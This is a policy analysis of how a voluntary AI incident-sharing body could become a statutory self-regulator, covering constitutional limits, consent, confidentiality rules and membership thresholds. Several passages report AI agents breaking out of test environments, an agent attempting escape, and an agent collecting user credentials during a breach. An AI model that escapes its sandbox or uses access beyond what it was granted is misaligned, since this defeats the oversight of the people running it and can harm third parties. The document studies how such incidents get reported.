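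In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the US Supreme Court upheld the system for financing a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. Telephone companies pay into the fund. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides what the telephone companies must contribute. The Court ruled six to three, in part because the private company only advised and the agency made the decision. The ruling supports the case for an AI body that gathers information and makes recommendations. It offers less support for one that imposes penalties, because the private company in that case did not impose any.

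FINRA itself lost part of a case in 2024. It had started a fast process to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage firm, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. An appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case. The court made this preliminary decision because expulsion could destroy the company before any government official had looked at the case. A fine does less lasting damage if the supervisor can cancel it later.

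Thomas's July design addresses most of the objections in these rulings. The supervisor would approve every rule and could edit it within limits, which would meet the Fifth Circuit's first objection. The supervisor could also enforce the rules directly against a developer and hear appeals. Thomas would normally leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the supervisor, whereas the April version let the Forum suspend a model itself. The July arrangement is legally safer after the Alpine case, because a few months off the market could ruin an AI developer just as expulsion could ruin a broker.

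The July design still has one weakness, because a model would have to pass the private body's evaluations before anyone could deploy it. A failed test would therefore keep the model off the market while the developer appealed, and a court might see that as another penalty imposed before review. A statute could reduce the risk by setting a short deadline for the supervisor to decide, or by letting the developer release the model under temporary safeguards during the appeal, as the Cato Institute suggests.

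### Control and speed

The Cato Institute objects more broadly that making a private regulator constitutional may remove the reason for having one. Congress would choose a private body because it can act quickly, but every approval, appeal and review that a court requires slows it, until it resembles the agency it was supposed to improve on. FINRA's history since 1934 fits this account.

Thomas proposes different procedures for different decisions. A small update to a test could take effect immediately, as a minor FINRA rule does, and the supervisor could suspend it afterward. A new rule would need approval, but the statute would require a decision within months. This seems workable for technical standards, where a short period of error is tolerable.

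The case for requiring an agency to approve a private body's orders is less convincing in emergencies. A private body would have had only two days in July to order OpenAI to keep its cyber evaluations suspended, and an agency's approval could easily have come too late. Giving the agency the power to issue such orders, with the private body advising it, would be quicker.

### Whether a demand for data is like a fine

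The constitutional objections could also apply to a body that only collected incident reports, even though a company that answered its questions could carry on with its business. The Cato Institute groups decisions that compel disclosure with sanctions and suspensions. It would leave them to a federal agency or have them take effect only after a prompt, independent review by one. The Fifth Circuit also treated the Horseracing Authority's power to demand records as part of the enforcement that the FTC did not control.

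Courts have good reasons to treat a demand for information more leniently than a fine. The demand doesn't take money from the company or determine guilt. The company can often challenge it before handing anything over, which addresses the main problem in the Alpine case. The demand may also be narrow, such as a request for one week of logs from one system.

Unlike a wrongly imposed fine, which can be refunded, the disclosure of a trade secret to a rival cannot be undone. The logs of an AI agent may show how its developer trains and tests models. If employees on loan from competing companies could read them, the arrangement would come close to what troubled the Court in *Carter Coal*, where private parties had power over businesses whose interests conflicted with theirs. The risk depends heavily on who sees the information a company provides and who can punish a company for refusing to provide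 it.

The arrangement most likely to survive a constitutional challenge would have Congress define a reportable incident and impose the duty to report it, so the private body would not be making law when it received reports. The body's analysts would study the reports and warn other developers. If they needed more information, they would ask the supervisor to issue a demand, and a court would enforce it.

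The telephone fund offers a precedent for compulsory reporting to a private body. FCC rules require telephone companies to file revenue reports with the same private company that estimates the fund's needs, though the Supreme Court was not asked about the reports themselves. The disadvantage of having the supervisor review and approve each request is delay. A day's wait might have mattered a great deal before July 7, but it would have mattered little after July 16, when Hugging Face announced its breach.

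### The objection about appointments

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, would object even with better supervision. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) bases the objection on the Constitution's Appointments Clause rather than the nondelegation doctrine. That clause requires the president to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them, and Congress can allow simpler procedures only for less senior officers. FINRA's staff examine companies and enforce federal law, but nobody appointed them in any of these ways. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI regulator modeled on it would be too.

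Morgan and Thomas disagree about whether a private board's independence from the president is an advantage. Thomas observes that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on a private board, which would be outside the president's control, to protect AI safety rules from changes of administration. Morgan considers that independence a defect because, on Morgan's view, the people who carry out federal law should answer to the president. The supervisor's power to approve rules and hear appeals does not resolve this disagreement.

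Giving the government more say over an AI body's board could make it harder to argue that the Appointments Clause does not apply to the body. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government for purposes of constitutional rights, because Congress had created it for public ends and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

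Morgan's argument would apply to FINRA and perhaps NERC as well as to an AI regulator, and judges may be reluctant to strike those bodies down. The foundation is also involved in the dispute, having filed a brief against FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The court in the Alpine case did not decide the appointments question, but a later court could. Congress could limit the damage by writing the statute so that the duty to report would survive if a court struck down the private body's other powers.

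### Industry capture

A lawful body could still serve its members at the public's expense, which economists call regulatory capture. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Eastland and Cook report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan. Their praise adds to the worry because, although they may sincerely want effective rules, they may also expect a body run partly by the industry to require less of them than Congress would.

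Thomas accepts the danger but argues that every alternative shares it. AI companies already influence policy by lobbying in private, and a self-regulatory organization would at least have to publish its proposed rules and take comments. Compliance would cost little compared with the billions needed to build a leading model, so large developers would gain less from using rules to keep newcomers out. Thomas adds that the organization would have perhaps a dozen members, so officials and the public could watch each one closely, whereas a fraudster such as Bernie Madoff could hide among the thousands of firms in FINRA.

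That comparison is not entirely reassuring, because Madoff's prominence may have protected him more than the large number of other brokers did. He had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and was well known to the people who regulated brokers. Every member of an AI body would also be prominent.

The July article adds stronger safeguards. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors, as at FINRA, whose board has 12 public and 10 industry members. A levy on computing providers would fund the body, so no developer could threaten its budget by leaving. The supervisor could penalize the body for failing to enforce its rules and act against a developer directly. Thomas also expects rivalry to help, because a developer that already meets a costly rule will want its competitors to meet it too.

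Rivalry among members is a weaker safeguard when they all benefit from the same leniency. In 1994, researchers found that dealers on Nasdaq, which then priced shares in eighths of a dollar, were avoiding odd eighths for many leading stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. Although the dealers competed every day, the private body meant to police them had not stopped the practice. The SEC responded by requiring more members of the public on the body's governing board.

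AI developers likewise share an interest in a narrow definition of an incident. Mascellino reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which their models went beyond a test environment. Each might like to see the others investigated, but all three would avoid trouble and embarrassment if such cases did not count as incidents. Thomas would let the supervisor decide which developers the law covers, because the existing members would otherwise set its scope to suit themselves. The same reasoning applies to which events developers must report.

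## Consent: what members agreed to and what a statute can change

Even if a statute survived the constitutional objections, the companies that built the sharing body could still complain that they had joined something voluntary and told it things they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Their complaint combines several kinds of consent:

- A company agrees to join the body, and can normally withdraw that consent by resigning.
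- A company agrees to particular uses of what it shares, such as the nine safety and security uses in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.
- The body itself agrees to take on public powers, as NERC did when it applied for certification.
- Third parties may or may not agree to the use of their data in a report. A full account of the Hugging Face breach would have included the 14 user credentials that an agent found, but those users had no agreement with the Forum.

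A legislature can do without some of these consents more easily than others.

### Whether every member has a veto

The argument that a body's conversion needs every member's agreement has three premises:

1. Members joined and shared information on the promise that sharing would be voluntary and its use limited.
2. Giving the body a power to compel changes those terms.
3. Nobody can change the terms without every member's consent.

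If all three are true, any one of the Forum's six members can block the change.

The first premise is largely true of the Frontier Model Forum, which describes its agreement as deliberately narrow, partly because clear limits encourage members to keep taking part. But the members and the Forum agreed to those limits, and no legislature promised to keep them. Any company that signs a contract accepts the risk that the law will change.

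Whether the second premise holds depends on how the legislature designs the scheme. Switzerland kept its voluntary exchange and added a separate reporting duty. A similar AI law could leave the Forum's agreement unchanged. The agreement's terms would change only if information shared under it were used for the compulsory scheme, for instance if an enforcement officer could access the Forum's archive.

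The third premise is true of the members but not of a legislature. Under ordinary contract law, five companies cannot rewrite an agreement that binds a sixth without its consent, unless the agreement lets a majority amend it. A legislature can leave the agreement as it is and require every large developer to report incidents from a certain date, whether or not the developer has joined a voluntary body, as California did in SB 53. The members' support would make such a law easier to pass, but the law would be valid without it.

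### The UK Takeover Panel

Britain gave legal powers to the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, which had long claimed to rule by consent. The Panel has overseen company takeovers since 1968, at first under a code without legal force, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*. In the 1980s, financial and business associations appointed most of its roughly dozen members, and the Bank of England chose the chairman and deputy chairman. It could reprimand a company privately, censure it publicly or refer the case to an organization with stronger powers, such as the stock exchange, which could expel its own members for breaking the code.

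Before the Companies Act 2006, the Panel had no formal power to demand information. Financial firms had to help it under their own regulator's rules, but it relied on everyone else to cooperate voluntarily, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*.

The pressure to change came from an EU directive, which gave member states until May 20, 2006 to put common takeover rules into national law. The Panel worked with the trade department on the draft legislation. In the Takeover Panel's *The Implementation of the Takeovers Directive* (2005), it listed the conditions it considered essential:

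- control over its own organization and procedures;
- independence;
- an unchanged relationship with the companies it regulated;
- little risk that bidders would use lawsuits as a tactic;
- the power to decide which companies and deals to cover beyond the directive's minimum;
- a single code containing all the detailed rules.

The Takeover Panel believed the government's bill met these conditions. Interim regulations gave the Panel's code legal force on May 20, but only for bids that the directive covered, according to the Panel's *RS 2005/5* (2006). The *Companies Act 2006* (2006) then put the rest of the Panel's work on a statutory basis.

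The act names the existing Takeover Panel and gives it power to make rules, issue directions and impose sanctions. Section 947 lets the Panel require a person to produce any document or information it reasonably needs for its work. The Panel's *Requiring Information and Documents* (2020) describes this as a power over "any person", so the power does not depend on membership.

In return, companies got legal protection for the information they handed over. While a business is still operating, the Panel may not disclose information about it without its consent, except to carry out the Panel's own functions or in other ways the act lists, such as disclosure to certain regulators. Unlawful disclosure is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

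Parliament did not need the agreement of every company that might make a takeover bid. The Panel's consent mattered more in practice, because a cooperative Panel could help shape the law. The Panel, which supported the bill, predicted that the change would have little effect on its daily work and that it would still seek compliance through consensus. This prediction is not evidence of what happened afterward.

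### What the Datafin case had already decided

Twenty years before the act, an English court ruled that the Panel's power did not come from consent alone. In 1986 the companies Datafin and Norton Opax were competing to buy a printing company. Datafin complained that Norton Opax was working in concert with an investor, the Kuwait Investment Office, in breach of the Panel's code. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin asked for judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public decision was lawful and fair without deciding the matter again.

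In *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), the Panel argued that its authority came only from the consent of the people it regulated, so the courts had no power to review it. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The Panel's code applied to anyone who made a takeover bid, including companies that belonged to none of the associations represented on the Panel. Lord Justice Lloyd wrote of London's financial district, "The City is not a club which one can join or not at will." The government had also chosen to rely on the Panel instead of writing its own detailed rules, and official powers supported the Panel's decisions.

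The court in *Datafin* accepted that a body whose only source of power is consent would be outside judicial review. The Frontier Model Forum would probably be outside it under English law, since it has no power over non-members. That could change without a statute if the British government began using the Forum's findings to decide which developers to buy from. But the boundary is unclear. Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* describes a later test, whether a decision has a sufficient "public element", and reports the criticism that this is "very broad, not to say question-begging".

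Datafin still lost, because the court found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, expected courts to let the Panel's decisions take effect and review them later, so that companies could not use lawsuits to delay a bid. The American court in the Alpine case instead wanted the government to review decisions before they took effect. Under the English approach, an order to keep dangerous AI tests suspended could take effect at once.

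The Panel became accountable to the courts because of the power it already exercised, but it needed legislation to demand documents from everyone. An AI body could likewise face judicial review before it gained any statutory powers.

### Information that members have already shared

Past disclosures are harder to deal with than future duties, because companies made them under a contract that limited how the information could be used. A new statute may or may not override that contract. Section 947 of the *Companies Act 2006* exempts legally privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, but does not mention confidentiality agreements, so a private promise of secrecy probably does not excuse a refusal to answer the Panel. An AI statute could avoid a dispute by making this explicit, much as CERT-In's guidance does for promises to customers.

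In the United States, the answer also depends on whether a state or Congress passes the law. The Constitution limits the states' power to impair existing contracts, although courts often allow it for a sufficient public purpose. That limit does not apply to Congress, but Congress may have to pay compensation if it takes private property, which can include trade secrets.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the government to get its pesticides approved. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law had promised to protect trade secrets in such data. The Court held that breaking this promise could amount to taking Monsanto's property, but it rejected the company's claim for data submitted before or after those years. The Forum's members have a private promise instead of a government one, so their situation is not exactly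 the same, but a law that made their trade secrets public would probably lead to a similar claim.

A legislature could leave the Forum's archive under the existing contract, transfer it to the new body with the same limits, or transfer it without them. Removing the limits would give the authorities the most information at first, but companies would learn that later promises might not last. The authorities would lose relatively little by keeping the limits if the new body can obtain current information under its own powers.

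### Markings and control by the originator

Computer security teams often attach the limits to the information itself. Under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), the sender labels a message or document to show who may see it. A British government center created the protocol in 1999, and FIRST, the international forum of response teams, began standardizing it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter version.

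| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

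A recipient that wants to share more widely than the label allows must get the sender's explicit permission. The sender can also add other restrictions. The originator, meaning the organization that supplied the information, therefore keeps some control over where it goes next. If a developer sent the Forum a report marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the Forum would need the developer's permission before passing it to a government agency.

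Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels do not restrict how an authorized recipient may use the information. An agency that received a report with the sender's permission could use it to justify a fine without breaking the protocol. FIRST states that the labels are not intended to affect freedom-of-information laws, so marking a report TLP:RED would not by itself keep it from the public once an agency held it.

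Conversion could change the effect of a label already on a document. TLP:AMBER lets a recipient share information with its clients, and for teams with national responsibility, these include their "stakeholders and constituents". If the Forum became the national body for AI incidents, it might argue that it could send old TLP:AMBER reports to every developer it served. The companies that wrote those reports may have expected far fewer readers. A statute could prevent this by limiting each report to the audience its label allowed when the company shared it.

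### Australia's limited-use rule

Australia has had two limited-use rules since November 30, 2024. One is for its signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), and the other is for the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major incidents. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Bill 2024*, the government was worried that companies were telling ASD less, which made it harder to track threats and give timely advice.

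ASD's rule is in the Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024* (2024). It protects information about a cyber incident that has happened, is happening or could happen, including the discovery of an exploitable vulnerability. The affected organization, or someone acting for it, must have volunteered the information, or ASD must have obtained it with the organization's consent or received it from the Coordinator under the parallel rule. The rule excludes three kinds of information:

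- information that someone gave the government to meet certain legal reporting duties;
- information that is already lawfully public;
- information from which nobody could reasonably identify the organization.

ASD may share protected information only for listed purposes, such as helping the victim, preventing other attacks or advising ministers. It may not share it to help a regulator take action against the organization that volunteered it. The same limits apply to government bodies and companies that receive the information from ASD. In most proceedings, nobody can use a government body's copy as evidence against the organization that volunteered the information, and courts cannot force ASD staff to testify about the information.

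There are several exceptions, and companies can lose the protection by their own actions.

| Situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| The organization may have committed a crime | ASD may inform investigators, but the information is generally not admissible against the organization |
| Someone gives false information or obstructs officials | Prosecutors may use the information as evidence |
| A coroner or royal commission is investigating | The restriction on evidence does not apply |
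| A company makes the information public | The protection ends for whatever it has published |
| A regulator asks the company directly | The company must answer if the regulator has the power to require it |

The Australian Signals Directorate says the protection does not otherwise expire. But it is not a safe harbor, because a company remains liable for whatever it did wrong. Brookes reported in *Limited use but no ‘safe harbour’ for cyber data sharing* that industry had asked for a safe harbor, but the government decided against one.

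The Department of Home Affairs' *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* shows the difference between voluntary and required disclosure with an imaginary telecommunications company. Criminals steal its customers' data, and the company voluntarily briefs the Coordinator. It then has to give its regulators much the same information. The limited use rule protects what the company told the Coordinator but not what it told the regulators.

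This seems a fair compromise, because a company can ask for help without giving its regulator a ready-made case, and the regulator can still investigate with its own powers. But the exception for crimes weakens the assurance. Although the information is generally not admissible, it could lead the police to evidence that is.

The rule bars regulatory action only against the organization that volunteered the information, so it offers less to third parties. If Hugging Face had voluntarily reported its breach to ASD, the rule would have protected Hugging Face but would not have stopped ASD from passing the report to an Australian enforcement agency investigating OpenAI. Individuals have some separate protection because the Cyber Security Act (Parliament of Australia, 2024) keeps existing privacy law in force for information given to the Coordinator. A company therefore cannot waive its customers'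 privacy rights by agreeing to share their data.

A legislature can protect compulsory reports as well as voluntary ones. Australian businesses that must report a ransom payment get similar limits on how the government can use the report, although the government can still penalize them for breaking the reporting duty. If an AI statute did the same, a developer would not have to choose between a voluntary report that is protected and a compulsory one that is not.

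### A near miss shared the year before

A developer might tell the Forum in 2027 that an agent tried and failed to escape from a test. If the Forum gains power on January 1, 2028 to demand information and impose fines, it should not fine the developer for failing to file a report in 2027, when no law required one. A statute can make this clear by applying the reporting duty only to events after the starting date.

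The report in the Forum's files would keep its contractual limits unless the statute overrode them. But a power as broad as section 947, which covers any document the body reasonably needs, whatever its age, would let the Forum demand the developer's own logs from 2027. The Forum would know which logs to ask for because the developer had confided in it.

Australia's rule reduces this problem by having one agency receive the confidential information and other bodies enforce the law. In a converted Forum, the same organization might do both. The fairest solution would let the Forum use the old report to warn others and prevent harm, but not to penalize the developer. The same restriction would apply to evidence the Forum found only because of the report. This could lead to arguments about how the Forum found a particular log. It might also let some past wrongdoing go unpunished, but that is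 a small loss when the event harmed nobody.

The Australian act also leaves two points about the transition unclear. ASD's rule excludes information a company provided to comply with certain reporting laws, and the government can add laws to that list. If it added a new AI law that required a developer to report an old near miss again, the rule, read literally, might no longer protect the earlier voluntary report either. The Department of Home Affairs treats the two disclosures separately in its example about the Coordinator, which is the more sensible reading. The act also does not specify whether ASD's rule covers information companies volunteered before the rule took effect. An AI statute should settle both points.

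### A member that resigns the week before

A company that resigns from the Forum on December 25, 2027 withdraws its consent to membership, but it escapes the new power only if the statute applies to members alone. A law that covers developers above a threshold would still bind the company, and a power over "any person" would still let the Forum demand its documents.

After a company resigns, its former partners should still respect the original limits on information it shared, because they cannot forget what they learned and may have used it to repair their own models. The departing company should do the same for information it received from them. The Forum's published accounts of its agreement do not mention resignation, so members would have to look to the contract itself or to general law.

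Members that stay should get the same protection for their old reports as a member that leaves. Staying in the Forum for another week does not show that a company has agreed to new uses of everything it has shared. If the statute treated staying as agreement, cautious members would have a reason to resign just before it took effect.

The departing company might also ask the Forum to delete its reports. If the contract gives the company that right, the Forum would have to comply unless the law already required it to keep the reports. A legislature could require the Forum to start preserving records on the day the statute passes, even if reporting begins a year later. The same duty should cover the company's own logs, because a demand for evidence is useless if the company has deleted it.

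### Members who vote against conversion

If four of the Forum's six members voted against conversion, the legislature could still impose a reporting duty on all six companies. It would be much harder to make the Forum administer that duty. A statute could name the Forum without its agreement, but the members could stop paying for it or close it, and its staff could leave.

The legislature would do better to find a willing organization or create an agency. Section 215 allowed for this by inviting applications instead of naming NERC, and the Czech system lets a chosen operator decline the contract. The members' vote would therefore decide the Forum's future but not whether developers had to report incidents.

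A new body with a power like section 947 could still demand the Forum's archive, since the Forum would be a "person" in law. The statute could require the new body to seek information first from the developers that supplied it, and to go to the Forum only if a developer refused or no longer had the records. Developers could then object to a demand that was too broad or would expose someone else's data.

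A vote in favor would not by itself lift the limits on how the archive can be used. Members may have agreed that a majority can decide what the Forum does, but their information-sharing agreement is a separate contract. Unless that agreement lets a majority change the permitted uses, the two members that lost a four-to-two vote could still enforce its terms against the others for information they had already shared.

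## Membership: who is bound and who governs

A company can be a "member" of a body in three senses. It can belong by choice, as Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. It can be bound by law to follow the body's rules, whether or not it wanted to join. It can also have a vote on those rules or on the people who run the body. In a voluntary association, the same companies are usually members in all three senses. A statute can separate these roles, and an incident body probably needs that separation because some companies with useful information should not write the rules.

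In roughly 30 American states, lawyers must join the state bar to practice, but in New York the courts license and discipline lawyers, and joining the state bar association is optional. Google cites state bars as a model for its proposed regulatory organization, the FARO, but it also cites the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join because the states license them separately. The FARO would resemble the compulsory bars, since a company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Google wants industry representatives on the board but does not say who would elect them.

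Under Thomas's proposal, American developers above a threshold would have to obey the self-regulatory organization and could vote for its industry directors. Foreign developers would have to obey it but would have no votes or board seats. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would answer directly to the government supervisor and take no part in the organization.

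Thomas excludes foreign companies from governance partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. Congress would also never let a Chinese company vote on American rules, and foreign companies already list on US stock exchanges under rules they did not write. These are good reasons to deny foreign companies a vote, but weaker ones for withholding warnings from them. A French developer that has to report its incidents could still receive an alert about a flaw in a widely used software package repository.

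### Who gets a seat

In Thomas's design, the member developers would elect the industry directors together. One seat per company would make the board too large once independent directors joined, and make it easier for a single developer to push for rules in its own favor. Thomas accepts that each founding developer might need its own seat at first.

A new independent director would need the support of most industry directors and most existing independent directors. Thomas wants people the industry respects, but this rule also gives the industry a veto over the directors who are supposed to restrain it. The supervisor could reject a candidate but could not appoint one the industry had blocked.

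The victims of incidents might have no seat on the board. Hugging Face, for example, does not train models on the scale that would make it a member. Its staff might not count as independent directors either. FINRA's test, if the board used it, would exclude anyone with a material business relationship with a member, and Hugging Face's platform distributes models from several large developers. A statute could solve this by reserving a seat for companies affected by AI incidents.

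### Four ways to draw the boundary

Thomas would start with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The law would bind any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which only a few models on the market had reached by July 2026. A company can estimate this figure before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But compute doesn't measure what the resulting model can do. Google considers this test both too broad and too narrow, and would use 10²⁶ only until a better one is ready.

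In its June framework for US policymakers, Anthropic (2026) proposes a compute threshold ten times lower, but would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test matters for incident reporting because agents can escape during training, long before a model earns any revenue. A start-up that spent $300 million on a dangerous model and had few customers would still fall outside the law.

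A capability test would cover that start-up. Google wants one that assesses whether a model can give meaningful help with cyberattacks, or expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also expects such a test to become useful as dangerous models become cheaper to train. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies. A test run shortly before release comes too late to create a duty to report what happened in training.

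The government can also name companies or models one at a time. Thomas would reserve this option for newcomers that have plainly arranged their affairs to evade the rules. The Trump administration already uses it in a voluntary scheme for reviewing models. Under a June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", and the criteria may be classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the scheme, which annoyed smaller labs. Secret criteria are tolerable while the scheme is voluntary, but they would not be if reporting were a duty backed by fines, because a company cannot meet a deadline it does not know applies. A designation should therefore take effect only after the company has received notice.

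### Who may move the boundary

Any fixed number will soon be outdated, so the statute has to let someone change it. Thomas would let the supervisor decide, with advice from the self-regulatory organization. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, after consulting industry, academics and civil society, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

Google would let either NIST or the FARO write the capability test. If the FARO wrote it, its members could set it broadly to burden small rivals, or narrowly to exclude some of their own models. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects more broadly that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. An agency is the safer choice, provided the legislature sets outer limits and the agency must publish its reasons.

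### Five companies under four rules

The table applies each rule to five kinds of company. It shows who would have duties, not whether a particular event would count as an incident.

| Company | Compute (Thomas) | Compute and money (Anthropic) | Capability (Google) | Case-by-case designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US lab | Bound, with a vote | Bound | Bound | Bound if named |
| Start-up below the compute threshold | Not bound | Not bound | Bound if its model passes the capability threshold | Bound if named |
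| Foreign lab with open weights | No vote; companies deploying its models in the US carry the duties | Bound if it meets both tests, but hard to reach | Bound in principle, but hard to reach | Can be named, but hard to reach |
| Cloud host | Pays a levy and may not offer uncertified foreign models | Not bound unless it also develops models | Not bound unless it also develops models | Bound only if the statute covers hosts |
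| Victim, such as Hugging Face | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Bound only if the statute covers victims |

The compute rule doesn't cover near misses at a small company with an efficient but dangerous model. The financial test doesn't cover them either, and may also exclude a foreign lab that gives its models away and earns little from them. The capability rule covers both companies, but only after their models have been tested. The government can designate any developer it already knows about, so designation is least useful for one that has kept quiet.

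All four rules focus on developers and largely leave out the companies in the last two rows. In July 2026 those companies had some of the best information, since Hugging Face knew of its breach before OpenAI did and another company's service held stolen credentials. Under a law that bound only large developers, no one would have had to report the incident until OpenAI noticed it.

Requiring every possible victim to report would bind much of the economy. A more practical statute would let any victim report, protect what it reported, and require the agency to ask the major developers whether their agents were involved. Some victims would separately have to report under general cybersecurity laws such as CIRCIA.

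Cloud hosts need different treatment because they often compete with their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, develop their own models and also rent computing power to Anthropic. If hosts had to report suspicious activity by their customers, one developer would have to examine a rival's work closely and inform on it. The statute could instead require hosts to preserve records and answer an agency's specific demands. That would help investigators when a developer had lost or deleted its own logs.

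### Agents built on openly available models

Responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a threshold based on training misses a growing source of danger. An AI agent's risk depends heavily on what it can do without supervision and which tools it can use. An older model that can delete a hospital's files may do more immediate damage than a stronger one that can only write text.

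Open weights widen the gap. OpenAI has records of what an agent did when a company runs it through OpenAI's service, but if the company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the model's developer sees nothing it could report. The company running the agent and anyone the agent harmed may be the only ones who know that something went wrong.

Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain for deploying AI, and want the law to consider an agent's autonomy, tools and setting. They report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that openly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices, though this does not show how often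 such attacks happen.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, favor a narrower scope. They are mainly concerned with attackers who secretly tamper with a model, and propose an AI-ISAC through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence. They exclude models behind the frontier from their requirements, which they argue addresses the most significant risks without burdening smaller developers whose work poses limited danger.

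Each position is reasonable for a different kind of information. A state-backed attack on a leading model could affect millions of users at once, so a small group of developers may need to exchange secrets about it. Failures of ordinary agents are likely to be more varied, and nobody will learn from them if only six or a dozen companies report. But including every company that uses an agent would be expensive, and a similarly broad scope has helped delay CIRCIA's rule.

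A statute could set different reporting duties for different companies instead of drawing one boundary between those bound and those exempt. Large developers would report both incidents and near misses, while other companies would report only when an agent they operated had harmed someone else, regardless of which model it used. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file, which would help these smaller companies most.

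Thomas offers a way to find some of them. The supervisor would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed safety tests, and only those models could be deployed in the United States. Each deploying company would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards. Congress could require that declaration to include a promise to report incidents. The system would miss criminals running models at home, but they would ignore a reporting duty anyway. Thomas expects regulation to work better for businesses than for individuals, and argues that businesses account for most use.

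### Competitors at the door

The existing voluntary bodies have large gaps in their membership. Neither Nvidia nor xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and most of the Forum's members had not joined the alliance behind SAFE. Microsoft belonged to both, but the Forum's confidentiality rules might prevent the company from passing a warning between them.

A body's existing members have reasons to keep other companies out. A larger group is more likely to leak information, and a newcomer may take more information than it contributes. But a member may also want to exclude a rival so that the rival learns about dangerous flaws later than everyone else. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company was excluded to protect the body or to put a competitor at a disadvantage.

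American antitrust law already limits this kind of control. The Associated Press, a newspaper cooperative for sharing news, once let its members obstruct applications from their local competitors. In 1945 the Supreme Court upheld an order against those rules. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing one. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members, without explanation, to cut their private wire connections to a Dallas dealer. The Court held that the exchange should have given the dealer notice and a hearing.

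An AI body with legal powers would need similar rules for admission but different rules for expulsion. If the duty to report came from membership, expelling a developer for hiding an incident would release it from the duty it had broken. The statute should therefore impose the duty directly. The body could still suspend a company from the exchange of warnings for misusing them, but that would also leave the company's customers less safe.

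### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

The US government has tried letting industry decide who can join and, more recently, letting an agency decide. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), through which companies such as banks, power suppliers and water utilities could advise the government in private. Companies in each of 16 sectors formed their own coordinating council.

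The Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) let each council write its own admission criteria. A council could not require dues for membership, and the agency responsible for its sector had to confirm every year that its membership was balanced. Outside experts could attend by invitation, but CISA's *CIPAC FAQ* (2024) explains that they could not lead a group or help form its joint advice. An AI incident-sharing body could similarly let foreign developers or victims supply and receive information without voting.

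Self-governing bodies were not always open to new members. A former CISA employee wrote in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that membership could stagnate and that each sector's rules created barriers for newcomers. Kelly Murray, another former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers and data center operators served several sectors but did not clearly belong to any of them. Most AI developers would have had the same problem.

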